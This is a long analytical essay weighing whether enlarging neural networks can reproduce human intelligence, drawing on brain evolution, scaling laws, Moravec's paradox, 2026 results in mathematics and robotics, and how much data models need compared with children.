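If growth in hardware sets the pace of AI, as Shulman thinks, the most direct route to human-level intelligence may be to enlarge a network that already learns well. Several writers support this idea by noting that evolution seems to have done the same with the primate brain. But primates could already see, move, remember and learn before evolution enlarged their brains, so the comparison supports the idea only if today's networks are also a good starting point.

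### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* turned the biology into a prediction about AI. In outline, Cannell reasons like this:

1. The genome holds a limited amount of information, and evolution finds simple designs far more easily than complicated ones.
2. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, and the rewired ferrets suggest that a region's job depends on its input.
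3. So the brain is mostly a general learning system. Its inborn parts are the learning machinery, the rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits.
4. Artificial networks with simple learning rules had recently become the best at recognising images and speech, and some had developed features like those in the visual cortex.
5. So human-level AI could arrive at about the time when people can train networks with as much computing power as a brain.

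Cannell reported that one graphics processor could already handle a network with about 10 billion connections. At that rate, matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 10,000 processors, which a large organisation could afford.

The essay also cites blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in the visual cortex. They have to time the clicks, interpret the echoes and move accordingly, so Cannell infers that the brain can assemble new abilities from general parts.

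One reader objected that damage to one brain region can cause a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that the damage also destroys whatever the region has learned, so it would cause such disabilities in a general learner too.

Cannell also estimates that 99.999% of the adult mind, measured as information, comes from culture. That is about right for the share that doesn't come from the genome, but some of that share comes from individual experience, which is mainly how children learn to see and walk. Even 800 million useful bits in the genome would be only 0.0008% of the 10^14 bits the brain would hold at one per synapse.

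The last step is the weakest, because someone could have enough computing power to run Cannell's universal learner without knowing how to build it. The learner consists of six main systems rather than one uniform network. One of these is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that Cannell compares to a computer's central processor. In this account, they control which parts of the cortex pass information to which others.

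### Gwern and the test of GPT-3

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, Gwern Branwen (a pseudonym) recalls reading Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and thinking it ludicrous that a big enough computer would produce the right algorithm. He changed his mind gradually, as networks grew and people kept finding new uses for them. GPT-3 was the crucial test because it had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was 117 times the size, so it should have been unimpressive if size mattered little.

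GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that stacks many copies of one kind of block. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each block lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it. The argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* has four main steps:

1. Networks of this kind get better at predicting text in a regular way as they grow.
2. People's writing reflects logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the world, so a model can't predict it really well without learning about these things.
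3. A small network can do fairly well by memorising. With enough varied text, a general rule takes up less room than a list of examples. A model that has to complete millions of sums, for instance, does best by learning to add.
4. So a large enough network with enough data will develop general abilities, even though nobody designed them.

None of these steps relies on a fact about brains. Gwern mentions the enlarged primate brain as a parallel and cites Cannell's essay as an example of one design serving many purposes. His hypothesis could therefore be right even if the human brain were unusual.

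He contrasts it with a weaker scaling hypothesis, which he attributed in 2020 to the AI company DeepMind. On this view, researchers must first find the right algorithm for each of the brain's main functions, such as long-term memory and exploration, and can then scale them all up. The primate evidence supports the weaker hypothesis at least as well as the stronger one, because every primate brain that evolution enlarged already had all these functions.

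To show why small improvements in prediction matter, Gwern compares a model that understands "he" and "she" with one that guesses between them. The first model's average error would be lower by less than 0.02 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the second model's mistakes. He concludes that the last small improvements require the most understanding, and that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it.

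His later essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* undermines that conclusion. It points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people, although it is much worse at most other things. GPT-2's advantage may come from unimportant words, while people predict the important ones better. If so, a model can predict text as well as people on average without matching their understanding.

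### A scaling law in numbers

A scaling law is a measured relation between a network's error and its size, data or training computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early examples in 2020. For models like GPT-3, Gwern uses the formula L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOPS for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

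GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, so its loss was 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or about 1.73. Raising e to this power gives 5.7, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. With a thousand times as much computation, the loss would be 1.24, equivalent to a choice among three or four tokens. The loss falls steadily as computation increases, but halving it takes almost two million times as much computation.

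GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 compared with about 2.3. Gwern writes that it halved, from about 3.3, but that figure is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, while the 1.73 uses natural logarithms, as the formula does. The correction helps his argument. If a fall of a quarter brought arithmetic, translation and the ability to learn a task from a few examples, the further 28% that the formula predicts for a thousandfold increase might bring at least as much. The formula can't predict which abilities would appear, though, and Gwern knew of nobody who could.

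### How brain scaling differs

The neuronal scaling rules describe how much tissue a brain needs to hold a given number of neurons. The closest equivalent in AI would be the relation between a model's parameters and the number of chips needed to run it. AI scaling laws instead relate a model's size to its performance. Biology has no comparable law because nobody has trained a wide range of species equally well and given them the same test.

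| Artificial network | Closest counterpart in a brain | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Synapses | GPT-3 had about 1/600 as many as a person but knew more facts |
| Training data | A lifetime's experience | Text is other people's experience, already put into words |
| Training computation | Signals between neurons over a lifetime | Much of a brain's activity controls a body |
| Loss | Rewards and perhaps many error signals | Nobody has a full list of them |
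| Backpropagation, the method for adjusting weights | Unknown | Nobody has shown that brains do anything equivalent |
| No clear counterpart | Sleep, growth and inborn drives | – |

Brains also learn from far fewer words, relative to their size, than language models do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter, and later models use far more. A person who takes in 400 million words by the age of 20 gets about four words for every million synapses, though words are only part of a child's experience. Gwern speculates that brains generalise well because they have far more connections than they seem to need for their data and change them quickly. He proposes testing this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with large adjustments at each step.

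*From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) uses scaling laws to explain why human brains are not larger. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D in equal proportion, which makes total computation grow with N². Gros supposes that an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train. A brain twice as large would then take 2² × 15, or 60 years. Networks often improve slowly for most of their training, so Gros thinks a person with the larger brain might be less capable than other people for the first 40 or 50 years.

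But Gros treats computation as if it were time. A brain with twice as many synapses also does about twice as much computation each year, so it would need 30 years, not 60. Larger networks also usually learn more from each example, so someone with the larger brain might be ahead well before finishing. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support the 60-year figure either. People have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and perhaps eight times as many dendritic spines, yet they take less than twice as long to grow up. Gros acknowledges that other limits, such as energy, may have determined the size of our brains.

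### Is the brain's complexity necessary?

The most common objection to the scaling hypothesis is that the brain is much more complicated than a transformer. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) contrasts the brain's great variety of areas, cell types and mechanisms with machine learning's single principle of adjusting a network until it does well on some measure.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered this objection in 2021 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo argues that our brains would still look just as they do, for several reasons:

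- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, or about 5,200 kilocalories a day on the earlier estimate, and would make birth even harder.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it had any young.
- Evolution tests huge numbers of animals anyway, so it can add specialised circuits at little extra cost.
- Evolved things are usually hard to understand. People built aeroplanes while much about how birds fly was still a mystery.
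- A clever animal without instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore serve evolution's goals without adding to intelligence.

If we would expect the brain to be complicated whether or not intelligence requires complexity, then the brain's complexity is very weak evidence that intelligence requires it. Kokotajlo accepts that some feature of the brain might still be essential, but he thinks a critic has to show both that AI needs the feature and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

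This is a strong reply to the objection, but it gives little positive reason to think a simple network will work. Kokotajlo's positive evidence is the history of flight. He guessed that aeroplanes appeared when engines first matched bird muscle in power relative to weight, and data his assistant then collected supported the guess. The example covers only one invention, and he calls it weak evidence. He also suggested that with engines a hundred times stronger, even a crude craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity would fly. As he later admitted, a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright, so extra power would not have removed the need to understand stability.

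Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that different tasks need different structures. The primary visual cortex has a thick layer for receiving input, while an area that detects motion has thicker layers for sending signals elsewhere. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same kind of block for everything. A typical one processes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by cutting it into 196 squares and treating them much like words. Seol thinks that developers chose this design because it suits their chips, and that it resembles only one part of the brain, the hippocampus, which links events and predicts sequences. Seol proposes a system with separate modules for sight, hearing, memory of events, short-term memory and choosing actions.

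Seol's best evidence comes from image recognition. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture, learned to recognise images from much less data than transformers needed, but transformers caught up once they had enough. In this case, the built-in structure reduced the data a network needed but was not essential to the result.

The argument from anatomy is less convincing. Seol describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip with 3,510 transistors. They knew every connection and could find transistors whose removal stopped the game *Donkey Kong* but not other games. Even so, they could not work out how the chip worked with these methods. Seol uses this to criticise attempts to infer what a brain computes from its wiring. But if complete wiring can't reveal that, the thickness of cortical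 layers is unlikely to show that two areas compute in different ways. Seol says only that such differences narrow the possibilities, which is fair but falls well short of showing that one repeated block isn't enough.

### Sutskever's graph

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used brain size to argue for alternatives to enlarging the same kind of model. In a December 2024 talk, which *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* partly transcribes, he recalled an argument he had made ten years earlier. Real neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few steps in a row when a person does something in a fraction of a second. If artificial neurons are roughly similar to real ones, a network with ten layers should be able to do it too. That similarity is doubtful, since copying a single cortical neuron took an artificial network with many layers. Even if a suitable ten-layer network exists, training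 may not find it.

Sutskever then said that pretraining as we know it would end. Computing power keeps growing, but the supply of data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI". He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass to suggest that there might be another way forward. According to *An observation on self-play*, most of the animals lie along one line, while the line for hominids (here, humans and our extinct relatives) is steeper. Sutskever took this as a precedent, because biology had apparently found a different kind of scaling and AI might do so too.

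Hominins could have produced the steeper line just by adding more ordinary primate brain tissue. Their brains tripled in size while their bodies grew much less, and any lineage with that history would produce a steep line. The number of neurons in a human brain is close to what the primate rule predicts for a brain of its mass. The steeper line reflects a change in brain size relative to body size, and an AI model has no equivalent of body mass, so the graph is a weak reason to expect a new scaling law in AI.

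However, Sutskever's concern about data doesn't depend on the graph. In November 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models still "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### What enlargement achieved

In 2020 Gwern asked whether developers would build models 100 times larger, train them on 100 times as much text, video and other data, and use them to run agents that learn thousands of tasks, such as coding, by trial and error. In October 2025 he added a note that this had roughly happened. By late 2026 the leading models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Most of these models still use a version of the transformer, which dates from 2017.

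Better algorithms contributed to this progress as well as size. On the growth rates in Scott Alexander's review, computation accounts for about 54% of the growth in effective computation and algorithms for about 46%, measured in orders of magnitude. The split is rough because some of the gain in efficiency probably came from better-chosen data, and because researchers need a lot of computation to find out which improvements work in large models.

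Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either share. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, as Gros explains, so developers train it further to answer questions. In recent years they have also had models write out their reasoning on problems with checkable answers and rewarded the successful attempts. A formula for the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure what a model gains from this training.

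Supporters of scaling can answer that better algorithms mostly save computation, so larger models would have reached the same point later without them. Gwern thinks this is true of the transformer, and that older kinds of network would probably have worked with more computation. It is harder to say this of reinforcement learning, which gives the model a different goal. The record since 2020 therefore supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which fairly simple and general methods achieve a great deal when developers enlarge them, but it doesn't show that enlarging GPT-3 alone would have been enough.

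### Learning from the human record

The biggest problem with using language models as evidence about evolution is that they learn from people. Gwern compares humans to cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen, because we constantly produce data that reflect our understanding of the world. The models' success therefore shows that a general network can acquire many human abilities from a record of people using them, but not that it could develop those abilities without the record.

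Language models learn from an enormous amount of existing human writing, much as children learn from the culture around them. Our ancestors had to create that culture, including its first stories, when none like it had existed.

Some evidence comes from systems that learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go and chess, learned by playing against itself, and became better than any person. But each game has fixed rules and a clear result, and AlphaZero could play millions of times. Models that have proved open problems also did more than repeat their training data, because nobody had written the answers down. But they had learned their mathematics from people.

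Researchers could better distinguish the two explanations by training a model only on text from before a date such as 1900 and testing whether it can make later discoveries. A harder test would put many networks in a simulated world with no human data and see whether they develop a language and pass on improvements. If they did, that would be much closer to what evolution achieved.

A related objection is that the enlarged primate cortex came with a body and with inherited drives, such as curiosity and an interest in other people. Without these drives, a bigger cortex might have learned little of use. Cannell's theory includes such drives, and Marblestone thinks they are a large part of what the genome specifies.

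Defenders of scaling have several replies. Kokotajlo argues that many instincts exist to make an animal reproduce, which an AI doesn't need to do. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern adds that training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks, whereas training on text has helped robots. He also notes that blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability, so a huge flow of sensory data can't be essential. On curiosity, he observes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times, which doesn't look like an efficient way to explore.

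These replies make it unlikely that a model needs a body to learn from text. They are less convincing on whether it needs drives, because blind and deaf people have the same drives as everyone else. The people who wrote the text also had these drives, and they chose what to investigate, argued about it and recorded what they thought was worth knowing. A model trained on their writing benefits from those choices whether or not it has any curiosity. A network that had to start without the text might need its own way to choose what to investigate.

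## Which skills machines find hard, and how much data they need

People have written far more about proving theorems than about loading dishwashers, so a network that learns from their writing should become good at mathematics before housework. Evolution suggests the same order for a different reason. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to how long ago each skill evolved. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes him describing the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience. He says abstract thought is a trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that it seems hard to us only because we have not yet mastered it.

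This became known as Moravec's paradox. If Moravec was right, engineers should find it hardest to reproduce the skills evolution spent longest refining, and fairly easy to reproduce the reasoning people are proudest of.

### Why an old skill might be harder to copy

A skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, points out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that being better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old enough but doesn't meet the second condition, because an animal gains little from being good at it while the rest of its species is bad at it. The reasoning that separates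 people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory, and 100,000 years is only about 4,000 human generations.

The genome is too small to store a billion years of detailed knowledge, so Erdil, like Marblestone, thinks evolution mainly improved the brain's layout and learning methods. Erdil also counts the eyes and ears among the main improvements. The leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms, at least for the skills that evolution selected for.

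He also suggests a way to tell which skills those are. In his view, a wide gap between average and excellent performers with the same training is a sign that machines will master the skill early, because strong selection removes differences between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. One reader illustrated this by comparing marathons with chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary person could walk it in nine, but giving an ordinary person the same multiple of 4.5 in thinking time would not be enough to beat a chess champion. Another reader objected that walking may seem easy only because nobody remembers learning it.

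Erdil used this reasoning in December 2024 to predict which work AI would take over first. His list included the abstract parts of mathematical and scientific research, software engineering, writing and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Predictions like this can be proved wrong, unlike most uses of the paradox.

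### Mathematics in 2026

The part about mathematics came true within two years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

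Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't suggest that the machines succeed by brute force, trying cases until one refutes a conjecture.

The results were also cheap to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October. It estimates very roughly that each took between one and 20 million tokens of computation and cost $100 to $1,000. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is as many words as someone could speak in 10 to 200 eight-hour days. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on around 9% of them, and 63% of the 372 results were complete solutions. Research mathematics has turned out to be much easier for machines than most people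 expected, but most of the 4,000 problems are still open.

These results fit other explanations as well as Moravec's. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. A model can therefore attempt many proofs and learn from the ones that work. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that such feedback may determine whether a kind of reasoning is easy for machines. Nobody can generate millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which of them are good. The same essay describes AI reasoning in scientific research as unsolved, which is no longer true of mathematics. But mathematics is also the field where checking is easiest, so the feedback explanation would predict AI's success there. Separating this explanation from Moravec's would require looking at recent human skills with slow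 or disputed feedback, such as running a company. Erdil expected AI to assist senior managers more than replace them, partly for lack of data.

### Robots in 2026

The evidence from robotics is more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, for a total of 100 scored attempts across all tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

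| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving a package | Every model, every time |
| Add a number on an abacus | Astra 10 out of 10 |
| Play a melody on a toy piano | Astra 10 out of 10; most models usually succeeded |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | Astra 10 out of 10 |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher | 5 dishes in 90 attempts by all models |
| Put laundry in a washing machine | Not one item by any model |

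The perfect score may not contradict Moravec, even though walking is far older than the abacus. Deciding where to go is a different skill from keeping one's balance, and a language model may only be doing the first. In Anthropic's experiments, models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

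The failures are more informative. Playing the piano and loading a washing machine both require hands, but piano keys are rigid and stay in place, whereas a heap of clothes changes shape when touched. A five-year-old can load a washing machine but would have to be taught to add large numbers on an abacus. The machines' difficulties in this comparison are consistent with Moravec's prediction.

Robots can achieve a high success rate on a single task. In November 2026, humanoids running two of Google DeepMind's models picked loose metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines and put them into containers in the right order, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the robots' speed. A 4% failure rate is also high for a factory, where each mistake can hold up the line. Success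 rates were lower for everyday actions. The new model took down a hanging mug in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for its predecessor, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

The pace of improvement is a bigger problem for Moravec's paradox than any single score. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, tracks five sets of tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then also began to improve quickly. If these skills need hundreds of millions of years of refinement, engineers seem to be finding a way around that requirement. Perhaps the skills took only a few months longer than mathematics,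 in which case the paradox would be right about the order but have little practical importance.

### Evolutionary age or lack of data?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that even the order is an illusion, because researchers notice only some tasks. Measuring how bright a picture is and playing noughts and crosses are easy for people and machines alike, so nobody discusses them. Predicting share prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly ignore them. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and looking only at those makes it seem that there is a paradox. The paper adds that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks.

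This objection holds against the popular form of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is weaker against the evolutionary version, which is about how old a skill is and how much it mattered to survival. Predicting share prices did not help our ancestors survive, so Moravec's argument does not imply that evolution made people good at it.

Vision is a more serious counterexample. Animals have had eyes for over 500 million years, and selection for better sight must have been intense. Yet neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in about 2012, well before they could write a decent paragraph or prove a new theorem. Recognising objects is only part of seeing, and those networks could not judge how to grasp the objects. Still, if skills that evolved earlier were harder for machines, language and mathematics should have come before object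 recognition.

The supply of data explains that case better. By 2012 the internet held huge numbers of photographs, and people had labelled over a million of them for ImageNet. Text was also plentiful, though using it well took more computation. Records of how hands move, with the forces involved, hardly existed. On this account, robots lag because they lack such data, and they should catch up as companies collect it.

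In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids says he "wildly underestimated" what they could do. He had chosen tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did them using vision alone, after people had guided the robots through each task by remote control hundreds of times.

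However, the lack of data can't be a complete explanation, because children don't have much either. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of practice at moving by the age of five. A hundred robots working around the clock would collect as many hours in just over nine days. The obstacle for engineers is that their robots learn too little from each hour. A person who has seen someone spread peanut butter once doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations, and that advantage might well come from a prior for using hands that evolution refined over a long time. So the two explanations overlap. Movement data is scarce relative to what today's learning systems need, and they need so much partly because they lack what evolution gave us.

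Text can also make up for some of the missing data. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Their results in the RoboColiseum tests of October 2026 were less impressive. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one of those systems at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one test, a model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the pot by its handles, it lifted it with both hands. Its training data must have mentioned pot handles many times, but the model did not use that information until prompted, which is a different problem from having no data on pots.

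### Sutskever's case for a better learning method

If people learn quickly only because evolution prepared them, they should be quick at old skills and slow at new ones. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that this is not what we see. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. This could be due to evolution, since driving relies on vision. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home and had seen little variety.
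2. Dexterity and walking could have the same explanation, because all our ancestors needed them.
3. Mathematics and coding are different. They did not exist until recently, so selection can't have favoured people who were good at them.
4. People nevertheless learn them reliably and from little data. This suggests that they have "just better machine learning, period", and not a complicated prior for each subject.

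Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He also says that a learner driver can tell without a teacher how badly a lesson is going, an ability that may depend on the inborn rewards that Marblestone emphasises.

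The usual reply is that new skills reuse old priors. Moravec himself said that reasoning works only because much older knowledge supports it, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* questions whether abstract reasoning exists as a separate skill. There is some evidence of such reuse. Newborn babies have a rough sense of number, and different people who learn to read come to use much the same patch of visual cortex. Mathematicians draw diagrams and talk about spaces and distances even when their subject has no physical shape.

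Culture is another reason a skill can be new and still suit the brain. People invented algebra and programming languages, and the versions that survived are ones that other people could learn. Long multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, and schools teach the easier system. So when a child learns arithmetic quickly, it is partly because earlier generations made it easier to learn.

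The ten-hour figure is also misleading because it leaves out the teenager's sixteen or so years before the lesson. A fair comparison would be between those ten hours and what a model can learn after pretraining. In the humanoid test, Astra had only five practice attempts at fitting a part onto a moving cart and then succeeded every time. So models can also learn some tasks quickly once they have the right background. But they need far more background than a teenager does, and even that didn't help on the laundry task.

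These replies weaken Sutskever's argument but do not refute it. A rough sense of number helps very little with calculus, and the genome is too small to encode useful priors for every subject people might invent. Any prior that helps with driving, algebra and coding must be very general, and a prior that general is hard to distinguish from a better way of learning, because a learning rule is itself a kind of prior.

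The difference still matters because engineers will have to build or train each head start into a machine if people benefit from many separate ones. If people mostly benefit from one good learning method, finding it would reduce the experience a machine needs for everything. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that such a method exists, but says it may take a lot of computation to run, because neurons may compute more than we think.

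### The size of the gap

At three-quarters of a word per token, the words a person takes in by the age of 20 compare with the training of language models like this:

| Learner | Words | Multiple of a person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20 | 30–400 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 225 billion | 560–7,500 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | about 11 trillion | 28,000–375,000 |

Inefficiency doesn't explain the whole gap. Llama 3 can use several languages and reproduce far more facts than any person could, and learning those facts requires data. A person also learns from sights, sounds and conversation, which the word count leaves out. A better test would train a machine on only as many words as a child hears and measure how much language it learns.

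In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears or reads. Much of the text is speech, children's books and other simple material. In the first year, the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions of words. This suggests that most of those trillions are unnecessary for learning how sentences work. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple comprehension, so the result doesn't mean that a child's supply of words is enough for everything a large model can do.

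In the 2024 competition, models that used more computation in training tended to score higher, even though all had the same limit on words. Entrants could also train on pictures along with text, but nobody who did so beat the organisers' own baseline models. Children presumably get more out of seeing what people are talking about, but researchers have not yet found how to give a small model the same benefit.

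Developers can partly make up for having less data by using more computation on each example. Some of the early winners trained on their text hundreds of times. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes, because a child doesn't hear the same years of speech repeatedly. Companies with trillions of words available have had little reason to use less data in this way, so the amount their models are trained on may overstate the amount they need.

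### Which cost stays high

Of the four requirements, experience is the one that recent progress has reduced least. Even a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician has trained on thousands of times as much text as a mathematician could read. The amount of computation also stays high, because a model has to process every token it trains on.

Developers have to train a model on all this data only once, though, and every copy benefits. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, divided among a million copies, come to 15 million each, or about 11 million words. That is less than the lowest estimate of what one person takes in by the age of 20. People can't copy what they have learned into one another's heads, so a million people each have to be educated separately.

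Needing a lot of data is therefore tolerable where people have already written the data down, as they have for most of mathematics, or where a machine can generate its own and check it. It is a much greater handicap where examples are rare, or slow or expensive to collect. A robot that needs hundreds of demonstrations to learn a task can still be useful in a factory, where it will sort the same brackets for years. It is less useful to a plumber, because the pipes are arranged differently in every house. Doctors facing a new disease have only a handful of cases to learn from, and more computation won't produce more cases.
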